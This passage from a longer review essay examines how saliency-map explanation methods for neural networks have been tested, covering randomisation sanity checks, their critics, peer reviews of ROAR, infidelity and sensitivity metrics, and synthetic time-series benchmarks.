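where $N(p)$ is the 3 × 3 block of pixels centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter's weight for the step from $p$ to $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the ReLU at $q$ is active and 0 if it isn't. The slope depends only on which ReLUs near the pixel are active. In a uniform patch of sky they are all in the same state, so the slope is the same everywhere. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and the slope changes with it, even if the filter is random. The authors wrote only that "perhaps" something similar happens in deeper networks.

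### The signs and the black pixels

Most of the group had already made a broader claim in an ICLR workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). According to its abstract, networks with random weights produce explanations that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. In a reply, which they titled as a note about the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis. As two of the method's three inventors, they had a stake in the result, but their argument is easy to check.

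The first choice was to drop the signs. If one map gives three pixels the scores 3, −2 and 1 and another gives them −3, 2 and −1, the maps disagree completely, but without signs they are identical. The second was to include black pixels in the comparison. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives a black pixel zero credit because its value is the same in both images. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most of their pixels, even if the networks compute different things. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in only half of their positions.

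When the critics left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after the authors' first randomisation step and settled at around 0.4, about what they got by multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown it can be trusted, and they agreed that careless pictures could mislead people.

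A note later added to the workshop paper states that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses these concerns. *Sanity Checks* reports correlations with and without signs and no longer treats all the methods alike. None of the three NIPS reviews mentions the signs, and Reviewer 1's summary of the submission still lists Integrated Gradients among the methods whose maps barely change. The most important correction to the paper's findings therefore seems to have come from outside the review process.

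### A seven, a near miss and an eight

NIPS's published reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) include three reviewers' comments but no rebuttal or meta-review. Reviewer 1 gave the paper a 7 for its novelty and potential impact, but would not have argued too strongly against rejection because of flaws in the experiments and presentation. The reviewer wrote that the paper's test "can't identify really good explanations, only bad ones", and that optimising for it would not get the field much further. Yet the same review advised naming the test so that other papers could cite it and optimise for it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) appeared within a year.

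Reviewer 1 also asked what people should conclude from saliency maps, and whether the tests would help find methods that lead users to correct conclusions. The reviewer wrote that most saliency papers ignore these questions, and cited Doshi-Velez and Kim's framework. Been Kim also co-wrote the paper under review, though double-blind reviewing should have kept the reviewer from knowing this.

The most specific objection in the three reviews was about Guided GradCAM. Its maps looked to Reviewer 1 "pixel for pixel" the same as the guided backpropagation maps beside them. They should have differed, because Guided GradCAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In one example, the GradCAM map was zero in the top left corner, so the Guided GradCAM map should have been zero there too, but it wasn't. The reviewer also noticed that the paper misdescribed both guided backpropagation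 and GradCAM, and asked whether guided backpropagation had been implemented correctly. The objection mattered because an error that left out the multiplication could by itself have produced one of the two failures the paper reported.

Reviewer 2 called both tests sound but placed the paper marginally below acceptance. The reviewer objected that the authors said saliency maps resemble edge detector output without measuring the resemblance, which they could have done with a simple correlation. Reviewer 2 also didn't find the resemblance surprising, since networks do process edges, and complained that the discussion section contained more experiments instead of explaining the earlier ones.

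Reviewer 3 enjoyed the paper and had the best objections to its reasoning. One was that a network trained on shuffled labels still has to recognise a particular zero to memorise that it is a "7", and may do so by the same strokes that an ordinary network uses to classify it. The correct map could then be much the same for both networks, and a method that correctly showed this would fail the test. Reviewer 3 still agreed that one would hope to see a difference.

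Reviewer 3 also objected to how some methods handle black pixels. Any method that multiplies by the input treats their value, zero, as special. This makes some sense in MNIST, where black means no stroke, but in a photograph black is just a colour. The reviewer thought this was the real problem with such methods and that the paper's findings about them were a side effect of it. The reviewer also doubted that edges in the map of a one-layer network were a fault, because such a network is more or less an edge detector.

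Reviewer 3 asked for the paper to include methods designed to overcome the known weaknesses of gradients, such as PatternNet and prediction difference analysis, and to state clearly which methods to use. After the rebuttal, the reviewer was pleased with the added methods and ImageNet results and raised the rating to 8, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the shuffled labels.

### What the authors repaired

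The current version of the paper dates from November 2020, so some of its changes may have come after the conference. It describes guided backpropagation and GradCAM correctly, names the rank correlation and specifies how the authors drew the random weights. An appendix adds runs that randomise the network from the input upwards, as Reviewer 1 had requested. It also adds tests of DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a perturbation method. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. The authors cite PatternNet and prediction difference analysis but don't report testing either. They also give similarity scores between the maps and the edge detector, which is roughly what Reviewer 2 had wanted, and state clearly which methods passed and which failed.

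The paper now defines Guided GradCAM as the product of the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, but still reports that it shows no change at all while GradCAM alone is sensitive. Wherever GradCAM drops to zero, the product must also drop to zero, so both results can hold only if GradCAM changed very little. GradCAM's SSIM scores suggest such a small change, but the paper's summary describes it as sensitive. Reviewer 1 may have been right to suspect an error in the code, and the paper does not say whether there ever was one.

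The authors did little about Reviewer 3's two main objections. They still infer from unchanged maps that a method ignores the relationship between images and labels, and they do not discuss which parts of an image a memorising network would use. The shuffled-label experiments use only MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Fashion MNIST poorly addresses the concern about black pixels because its images of clothes also have black backgrounds.

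The paper says that an analyst could conceivably mistake the saliency maps of a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones. This is a reasonable guess, but the authors did not test it by showing the maps to people. Evidence of how people judge the maps by eye would have strengthened the argument that doing so is dangerous.

No reviewer mentions a mistake in the paper's treatment of linear models. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the paper gives each pixel an Integrated Gradients credit of $(x_i - r_i)\,w_i/2$. The slope is $w$ all along the path, so the credits should be twice as large. As printed, they add up to only half the change in output, which violates the method's completeness property. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments.

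### Two other critical papers

Two papers submitted to ICLR 2018 also tested whether saliency maps behave as an explanation should. Hooker, Adebayo and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency methods*, changed the input in a way that made no difference to the model. Take one unit that computes $wx + b$. If someone adds a constant $c$ to every input and lowers $b$ by $wc$, the unit computes exactly what it did before:

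$$w(x + c) + (b - wc) = wx + b$$

The gradient is $w$ in both cases, but gradient × input gives $wx$ in the first and $w(x + c)$ in the second, so the explanation changes even though the computation does not. This generalises Reviewer 3's point about black pixels, because shifting the inputs changes which pixel value is zero. Hooker and colleagues found that many methods failed under such shifts, and argued that a saliency method should respond to a change in the input only as much as the model does. The paper appeared at a NIPS workshop in 2017 and as a book chapter in 2019.

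Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that dramatically alter its saliency map but leave the predicted label the same. They found such changes for images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The abstract published at the AAAI conference is slightly softer than the one in their 2017 manuscript. They wrote in 2017 that fragility could be "a fundamental challenge" to current approaches, but in the published version they call robustness a general challenge.

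The fragility result is weaker evidence against saliency methods than the other two. A network's slopes can differ between two nearly identical images, and a faithful gradient map must then differ too. The map would still be correct, though useless to someone who wanted a stable explanation of why the network classified the image as a bird. This defence doesn't apply to the constant shift, because the model computes the same thing before and after it.

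### When the right map stays the same

Yona and Greenfeld built their spliced photographs of espresso and baboons, which have a known correct map, to challenge the randomisation test. They started from the same worry that Reviewer 3 had about shuffled labels, but applied it to random weights. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network responds to the digit, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights it. A match between the two maps may therefore reflect the images in MNIST more than the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

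In the language of causal inference, the choice of task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. For an image $x$, a saliency method $S$, a network $M_t$ trained on task $t$ and a random network $M'$, they measure

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

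Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added two artificial ones. In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Its guided backpropagation map for a whole digit was clearly different from the random network's. In the second task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Given the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the network trained to name shapes and the digit for the network trained to name digits.

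That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the model. On these tasks, it passed the sanity checks just as the plain gradient did, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the checks to prefer one method to the other. They accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but think this requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

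Their evidence also has gaps. They tested only two methods and judged example maps by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The researcher also chooses the weights in the sum. They made the ordinary digit task and the half-digit task equally likely, though few people need a network that detects missing halves. The original finding still matters to a developer debugging an ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs, because guided backpropagation produces the same map for a trained network and a random one. But the developer can no longer conclude that the method would hide a mistake if the network relied on the wrong object. Adebayo and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

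Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text. They also confirmed that methods that multiply by the input copy the input's patterns into the map regardless of the model's weights.

### Noise passes the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with a test that hides parts of the image, much as Reviewer 3 had suggested in 2018. They covered the regions that each map marked as important with blurred patches and measured how far the network's score fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test had ranked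 guided backpropagation below all three. Several of the researchers had helped create LRP, so they too were defending their own method.

They gave two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that the test rewards noise. SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which the test reads as a strong response to randomisation. A method that ignored the network and printed random static would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, and this may be part of why they do so well.

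The second reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from below also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the case where two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit. If every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second, and the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in such a network, its class scores stayed closely correlated with the old ones, so a good explanation should have stayed similar too.

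Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This fits Reviewer 1's view that the test can only expose bad explanations. It also counts against the habit of presenting a lower similarity score as a better result.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the randomisation test on new methods, and they don't always heed the warnings about it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and randomises it layer by layer. The paper concludes from the resulting low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support this conclusion, because random static would also have produced low similarity. The paper also computes the rank correlation on absolute values, a choice Sundararajan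 and Taly had criticised seven years earlier.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) is more careful, citing Binder and colleagues' objections and calling the test a complementary diagnostic tool. It also reports an unflattering result for SplitLRP, one of its own methods. Randomising the last three layers of a standard image network left SplitLRP's maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG similarity of about 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. SplitLRP would fail the test on either of the first two measures but might pass on SSIM, and Adebayo and colleagues never set a threshold for how much a map must change.

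Surveys treat the original finding as established. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) lists both the constant-shift and randomisation results among the field's documented limitations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and repeats that guided backpropagation fails the random-weights check. Yona and Greenfeld had shown that this failure depends on the task. Researchers have since applied the comparison with a random network to sparse autoencoders as well.

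## How reviewers judged metrics for explanations, 2019 and 2020

A randomisation test can disqualify a saliency method, but it can't rank the methods that pass. Ranking them requires a metric, a rule that gives each explanation a score. NeurIPS accepted two papers proposing such metrics in 2019 and a third in 2020. All three were hard to review because a good metric gives better scores to more accurate explanations, and without ground truth nobody could say which explanations were accurate.

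### Removing pixels and retraining

Authors who wanted to score a map numerically often used deletion metrics, which remove the pixels the map marks as important and measure how much accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy may fall because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training, and not because the missing pixels mattered. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that got 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs right. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, it got 0.5% right. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way got 63.53% right, so much of the information was still there, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

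All four researchers had also worked on the constant-shift test of 2017. Their new metric, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has three steps:

1. Train a network, then use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Do this five times and average the results.

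A method scores better the further the accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector. They evaluated 18 methods on photographs from ImageNet and photographs of birds and food. Including a reversed version of the test, the evaluation required 540 modified datasets with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

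### Four informative features out of sixteen

To check ROAR itself, the researchers made up data for which they knew the answer. Each example has 16 features, given by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

Here $z$ is a random number, and the label indicates whether it is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features, with strengths set by $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each.

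Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to this data and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. They reasoned that a good metric should show no loss of accuracy until those 12, or 75% of the features, are gone. ROAR behaved this way, but without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look like a good one.

This looks like a clear win for ROAR, but the formula allows another reading. Suppose one feature is $z + \eta$ and another is just $\eta$. The second says nothing about the label by itself, yet a model can subtract it from the first and recover $z$ exactly. The linear model does something similar with the made-up data. Given plenty of examples, least squares produces weights proportional to

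$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{d} + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

and these are generally not zero for the 12 "uninformative" features. The model uses those features to cancel the shared noise, so removing them really does hurt it. A retrained model copes because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features with one another. The answer key therefore records which features carry the label, not which ones the original model used. The test without retraining was arguably right about the model. None of the published reviews mentions this.

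### Worse than a random guess

The three basic methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) scored worse than the random ranking on all three collections of photographs and at every level of removal. A retrained network kept more of its accuracy when it lost the pixels these methods ranked most important than when it lost pixels at random. The methods also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad's averaged maps scored below random too, and for two of the three basic methods they were worse than a single map.

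Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. Both seemed to remove whole objects from the images, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over a wider area. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why this happened or why it helped, and left the question to future work.

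### What a retrained network can reveal

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Reviewer 2 called the idea "simple, original, and clever" but asked what ROAR, the paper's benchmark, measures. A saliency map is supposed to show how one network makes its decisions. ROAR scores the map by how well other networks perform after training on different images, so in the reviewer's view it doesn't test whether the map is faithful to the original network.

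When features are duplicated, ROAR can score a wrong explanation above a faithful one. Suppose features A and B are identical, and either one reveals which of two equally common classes an example belongs to, while feature C is noise. The original model reads only A, so a faithful explanation gives all the credit to A. When A is removed, the retrained model reads B instead and loses no accuracy. Removing C next doesn't change accuracy either. But if an explanation wrongly says the model uses both A and B, removing those two leaves only noise, and accuracy drops to 50%, which ROAR counts as a better result. The ordinary deletion metric would have ranked these two explanations correctly, because the original model fails as soon as it loses A.

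Reviewer 2 raised a more realistic version, using a dataset called decoy MNIST, in which a patch in the corner of each image indicates the digit. A network may learn to use only the corner. A faithful map would highlight the corner, which a developer would need to see because such a network is useless on ordinary digits. But under ROAR, a network retrained without the corner could use the digit itself, so accuracy would stay high. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would then score the faithful map below one that highlighted both the corner and the digit. The reasoning about duplicate features implies that it would.

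Hooker and colleagues partly answer this in the published paper. They acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is removed. They recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since a sudden drop would reveal such a set. In the example, this would show that A and B are duplicates, but not which of them the model had used. Hooker and colleagues also argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. The example is an exception, since B was among the removed features and the model never used it.

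The paper comes closer to the problem in a short warning that if a model explicitly selects its features, and so ignores some inputs, researchers should hide those inputs before retraining. Reviewers 1 and 2 found this passage confusing. In the duplicate example, following this advice would mean hiding B from the new model, and ROAR would then give the right answer. But that requires already knowing that the model ignores B, which is what the attribution method is supposed to find out. Hooker and colleagues wrote that deep networks don't have this limitation, but Reviewer 2's example of a network that looks only at corners suggests that they can have it, even if nobody designed them to select features.

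Reviewer 1 noted that the paper uses ROAR to evaluate attribution methods and "doesn't really evaluate ROAR itself", but thought this appropriate because the motivation was strong and there was no agreement about what such a metric should do. This was a generous standard for a paper whose main contribution was a metric. The reviewer also complained that the paper misrepresented human studies, which have people use an explanation as well as say whether they trust it, and wondered whether a model can count as interpretable if no person ever interprets it.

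### Whether a negative result counts against a metric

The sharpest disagreement was over the finding that most methods did equally badly. Reviewer 3 (whom Reviewer 1 calls R4) originally wrote that the "negative results" severely hampered the paper's significance, because ROAR barely distinguished between the methods, except for the two that did well. The reviewer would change the score only if the authors fixed the metric so that it showed empirical value.

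The reviewer's worry is reasonable. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three basic methods were only about four to five percentage points apart on each dataset. Either the methods are about equally poor or the metric is insensitive, and without ground truth the results can't show which. A wider spread wouldn't have settled the question either, because a metric can separate methods sharply and still rank them wrongly. Taken literally, the reviewer's advice would mean adjusting the metric until some methods scored clearly better than others.

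Reviewer 1 disagreed with Reviewer 3 after the discussion, writing that ROAR is only one way to analyse explanations and needn't account for every difference between them. Reviewer 1 still rated the paper a 7, though with less enthusiasm than before. Reviewer 3 raised their rating but said their concerns still stood. The authors' reply also annoyed Reviewer 3 because it described the review as a request for more datasets and methods, when the reviewer had only suggested smaller datasets as a way to improve the metric faster.

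Reviewer 3 recommended that the final version compare ROAR with a deletion metric that doesn't involve retraining, and that it examine whether ROAR favours a particular style of map. Grad-CAM, for example, produces coarse blobs, while gradients produce fine speckle, and a metric might score one style higher regardless of what the network does. Reviewer 1 endorsed both recommendations, and had already suggested testing Grad-CAM, expecting that coarse maps might do well.

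The NeurIPS committee discussed the paper "extensively and controversially", according to the meta-review. It accepted the paper because the simple metric and the results would interest the conference. But it asked for significant changes to the exposition and a clearer account of what was new, and considered it critical that the authors make the revisions promised in their reply. It also asked them to mention recursive feature elimination, an older technique that repeatedly drops the least useful features and retrains the model.

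The published paper discusses recursive feature elimination and compares results with and without retraining. Without retraining, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all appear to work. The paper still omits Grad-CAM and doesn't examine whether coarse maps have an advantage.

Negative results were welcome elsewhere at the same conference. In the NeurIPS meta-review of *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), a paper about making attributions harder to disturb, the area chair backed a reviewer's request to search for "negative results" about the brittleness of attributions, because examples would help readers understand how the maps behave. The two cases differ somewhat, since this paper had a working method and only needed to add its failures, while Hooker and colleagues mostly had failures to report.

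### Scoring the error in an explanation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed two metrics that need no retraining. The first, infidelity, treats an explanation as a set of predictions. If the explanation gives a feature a certain credit, it implies how much the output should fall when someone takes that feature away, and one can run the model and check:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f, x) - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

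$\Phi(f,x)$ is the list of credits the explanation gives to the features of input $x$ for model $f$, and $I$ is the amount subtracted from each feature. The explanation's predicted drop in the model's output is $I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)$, and the actual drop is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many random choices of $I$, so lower is better.

Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient gives each feature a credit of 1. Integrated Gradients, starting from (0, 0), gives each a credit of ½. Their predictions depend on what someone removes:

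| Removed | True drop | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Which method scores better depends on what the test removes. Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient 1 if the test always removes the whole input, but Integrated Gradients has ¼ and the gradient 0 if it removes one feature at a time. Shapley values have the same difficulty with the choice of payoff.

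Once the removals are fixed, one can calculate the explanation with the lowest infidelity. If all three rows of the table are equally likely, that explanation gives each feature a credit of ⅔. Its infidelity is 1/9, compared with 1/6 for Integrated Gradients and 1/3 for the gradient. Yeh and colleagues derived such optimal explanations in general and proposed them as new attribution methods.

Their other metric, sensitivity, is the most that an explanation can change when the input moves by no more than a small distance $r$:

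$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\rVert$$

The gradient of $x_1 x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, so moving the input by 0.1 also moves the explanation by 0.1. An explanation that never changes has a perfect sensitivity of 0, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledged that it is also vacuous. But they showed that smoothing an explanation in the right way can improve its sensitivity and infidelity together.

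### Attractive maps as evidence for a metric

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), Reviewer 1 considered the originality "incremental". Infidelity is a mean squared error, and the optimal explanation is the standard solution for minimising it. But the reviewer found the experiments compelling because the optimal explanations had much lower infidelity, which appeared to translate into "qualitatively better visualizations" and higher accuracy when people used the explanations. Reviewer 2 wrote that the human evaluations "provide a good validation for the measures proposed". Reviewer 3 said they knew little about metrics for explanations but also called the experiments strong, citing both people's subjective judgements and the quantitative results.

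None of this evidence shows that infidelity measures faithfulness. The new explanations score well on infidelity because Yeh and colleagues designed them to minimise it. Their better-looking maps show that they are plausible, and the human accuracy shows that people could use them. An explanation could have both qualities and still misdescribe the network, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined punctuation-highlighting system would. Infidelity was supposed to replace subjective judgement, but the reviewers trusted it because the explanations that scored best on it also did well with people.

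The argument for infidelity is better because the metric compares an explanation's predictions with what the model really does. That argument doesn't depend on how attractive the maps look. Which removals to test remains an open question, and on this Reviewer 1's technical comments were more useful than the praise. The reviewer asked for experiments with more of the removals that the paper discusses. The reviewer also asked what happens when the removal is always the same, because the formula for the best explanation then breaks down. In the example of $x_1 x_2$, if the test only ever removes both features, any credits that add up to 1 get a perfect score, so 5 and −4 do as well as ½ and ½.

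Reviewer 1 also questioned whether the comparison was fair. The authors had set SmoothGrad's noise level to 0.2, although a chart in their appendix suggested that about 1 was better, so the new methods may have beaten a poorly tuned version of SmoothGrad.

Reviewer 3 doubted that improving infidelity and sensitivity together was an achievement, because the two seemed highly correlated. But an explanation can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. An explanation that gives zero credit to every input has perfect sensitivity, but its infidelity in the $x_1 x_2$ example is 1, because it always predicts no drop in the output and the true drop is always 1.

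The authors' reply included "sanity check" experiments, new tuning for SmoothGrad and an answer about the formula. Reviewer 1 encouraged them to put as much of this as possible in the main paper. NeurIPS's three-sentence meta-review says that the response on adding a sanity check and other points "has increased our confidence". The sanity checks were presumably randomisation tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues, whose paper NeurIPS had accepted the year before. If so, reviewers had adopted the new test quickly. But a randomisation test can show that the new maps depend on the network, not whether infidelity ranks maps correctly.

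The meta-reviewer also told the authors to consider Reviewer 2's comment on the benefits of methods that don't work with features. Reviewer 2's posted review contains no such comment, so the public record omits at least part of what the committee read.

### Time series with known answers

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tried to supply the missing ground truth by building it into the data. A time series records one or more quantities repeatedly, such as a patient's temperature and pulse every hour, and can be laid out as a grid with a row for each quantity and a column for each time. The researchers generated grids in which they knew which cells held information about the label, trained several kinds of network to classify the grids, and checked whether saliency maps picked out those cells. The networks included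 recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

They scored the maps on precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that are informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that the map highlights. If ten cells are informative and a map highlights eight cells, six of them informative, its precision is 75% and its recall 60%. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers argued that scoring maps this way is better than relying only on how far accuracy drops when the highlighted inputs are removed.

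Ismail and colleagues found that saliency methods generally failed to identify important features reliably over time, mainly, they argued, because the methods mixed up time and features. A saliency map might show the hour when something changed but not whether it was the temperature or the pulse. To fix this, they proposed temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which measures how much each time step matters by hiding the steps one at a time, then scores the features within the steps that matter.

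In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Reviewer 1 was pleased to see saliency methods tested against "objective ground-truth" and wrote that such research had generally been more significant than interpretability papers with only subjective support. Few reviewers in these threads stated as clearly what kind of evidence they preferred.

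Reviewer 1 also wanted a comparison with simple masking, which sets one input to zero and records how the prediction changes. The authors ran it for the reply and concluded that masking took a lot of computation and "does not perform well", but their results were mixed. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on a measure combining precision and recall. On one of two datasets, masking beat the plain gradient for two of the three networks (0.348 against 0.237, and 0.382 against 0.288). It lost or roughly tied in the other four comparisons. TSR improved the gradient's score in five of the six comparisons but cut it from 0.334 to 0.103 in the sixth.

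### Whether the answers carry over

The other reviewers were more critical. Reviewer 2 doubted that the synthetic data covered most of the issues found in real data, and still thought the paper was not novel enough for NeurIPS after the authors' reply. Reviewer 4 thought the analysis was great, but that TSR took a lot of computation and was not new.

Reviewer 3 raised the most serious objection, that six of the seven datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time rather than real time series. A bright box in an image may begin and end abruptly, while each value in a real series usually depends on the ones before it. The reviewer asked why the authors hadn't used standard models of how a series evolves, and suspected that the main finding, that methods confuse time with features, was due more to how the authors had made the data than to the methods.

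The authors generated a new dataset in which the informative feature depends on its own past values, as the reviewer had suggested. They reported the same findings on it and pointed to similar trends in brain scans. Reviewer 3 acknowledged that the authors had taken a lot of care and raised the score from 3 to 4, but remained unconvinced.

In the meta-review that NeurIPS posted, the area chair was unusually frank about how close the decision was. Everyone liked the datasets with known answers, the area chair wrote, but these perhaps weren't enough for acceptance by themselves. The area chair found the reliance on images limiting, wasn't sure the new dataset was relevant, and saw merit in the criticism that synthetic results might not carry over to real data, but liked the idea of using the benchmarks as "a sort of a 'unit test'". In software, a unit test checks whether one small piece of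 code gives the right output in a case where the programmer knows what it should be, so it can show that something is broken but can't prove that the whole program works.

This is a sensible way to use synthetic ground truth, but a saliency map can score badly and still be faithful to the network. Suppose ten cells each carry the label. A network can classify every example correctly using only three of them, and a faithful map would then highlight those three and get a recall of 30%. Recall is measured against all the cells that contain the information, while the map is supposed to show which cells the network uses. ROAR's 16-feature test has the same problem. Neither the four reviewers nor the meta-reviewer asked whether the trained networks used all the informative cells, though the answer would determine how much of the poor recall was due to the saliency methods.

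The area chair recommended acceptance and advised the authors to add a wider range of interpretability methods, apply the analysis to more realistic data and show more convincingly that TSR was useful. Four years later, Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, still listed simple synthetic datasets and the use of custom baseline models instead of the latest ones among the weaknesses of existing work on time series. They were introducing their own extension of TSR, so they had a reason to emphasize those weaknesses.

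### How far the metrics agree

By 2022, metrics gave conflicting results on whether the plain gradient was a good explanation. It passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, which guided backpropagation failed. Under ROAR, both did worse than random. When Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image without retraining, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used a variant of ROAR on four image benchmarks and concluded that the gradients of ordinary networks may "grossly violate" the assumption that large values mark the features relevant to the task.

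Some disagreement between metrics is harmless because they measure different things. The randomisation test checks whether a map depends on the network's weights, while ROAR checks whether the highlighted pixels contain information that no other pixels can replace, so a map could easily do well on one and badly on the other. It is more troubling when small changes to a metric reverse its results, or when something irrelevant affects them.

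Reviewer 3's suspicion about the style of the map was well founded. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that maps with less information about a network's decisions can get better ROAR scores, and that ROAR-style metrics consistently score blurry maps higher. It found the same problem in ROAD, a later variant. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a map marks scattered pixels for removal, a retrained network can guess them from the pixels around them, but not if the map marks a whole patch. That may be part of why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which mark whole objects, did so well. The Grad-CAM experiment that two reviewers requested in 2019 might have exposed this problem four years earlier.

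Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced ROAR's worse-than-random result on three small image datasets and traced it to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first and those with strongly negative attributions last. A negative attribution can mean that a pixel is evidence for another class, and such pixels often lie on the object itself. For example, a hooked beak might add 1 to a network's score for "kite" and 2 to its score for "hawk". If the two scores were otherwise equal, the beak would lower the probability of "kite" from 50% to 27%, so it would get a negative attribution even though it raised the score for "kite". ROAR would then leave the beak in the picture, and the retrained network would learn to recognise kites by it.

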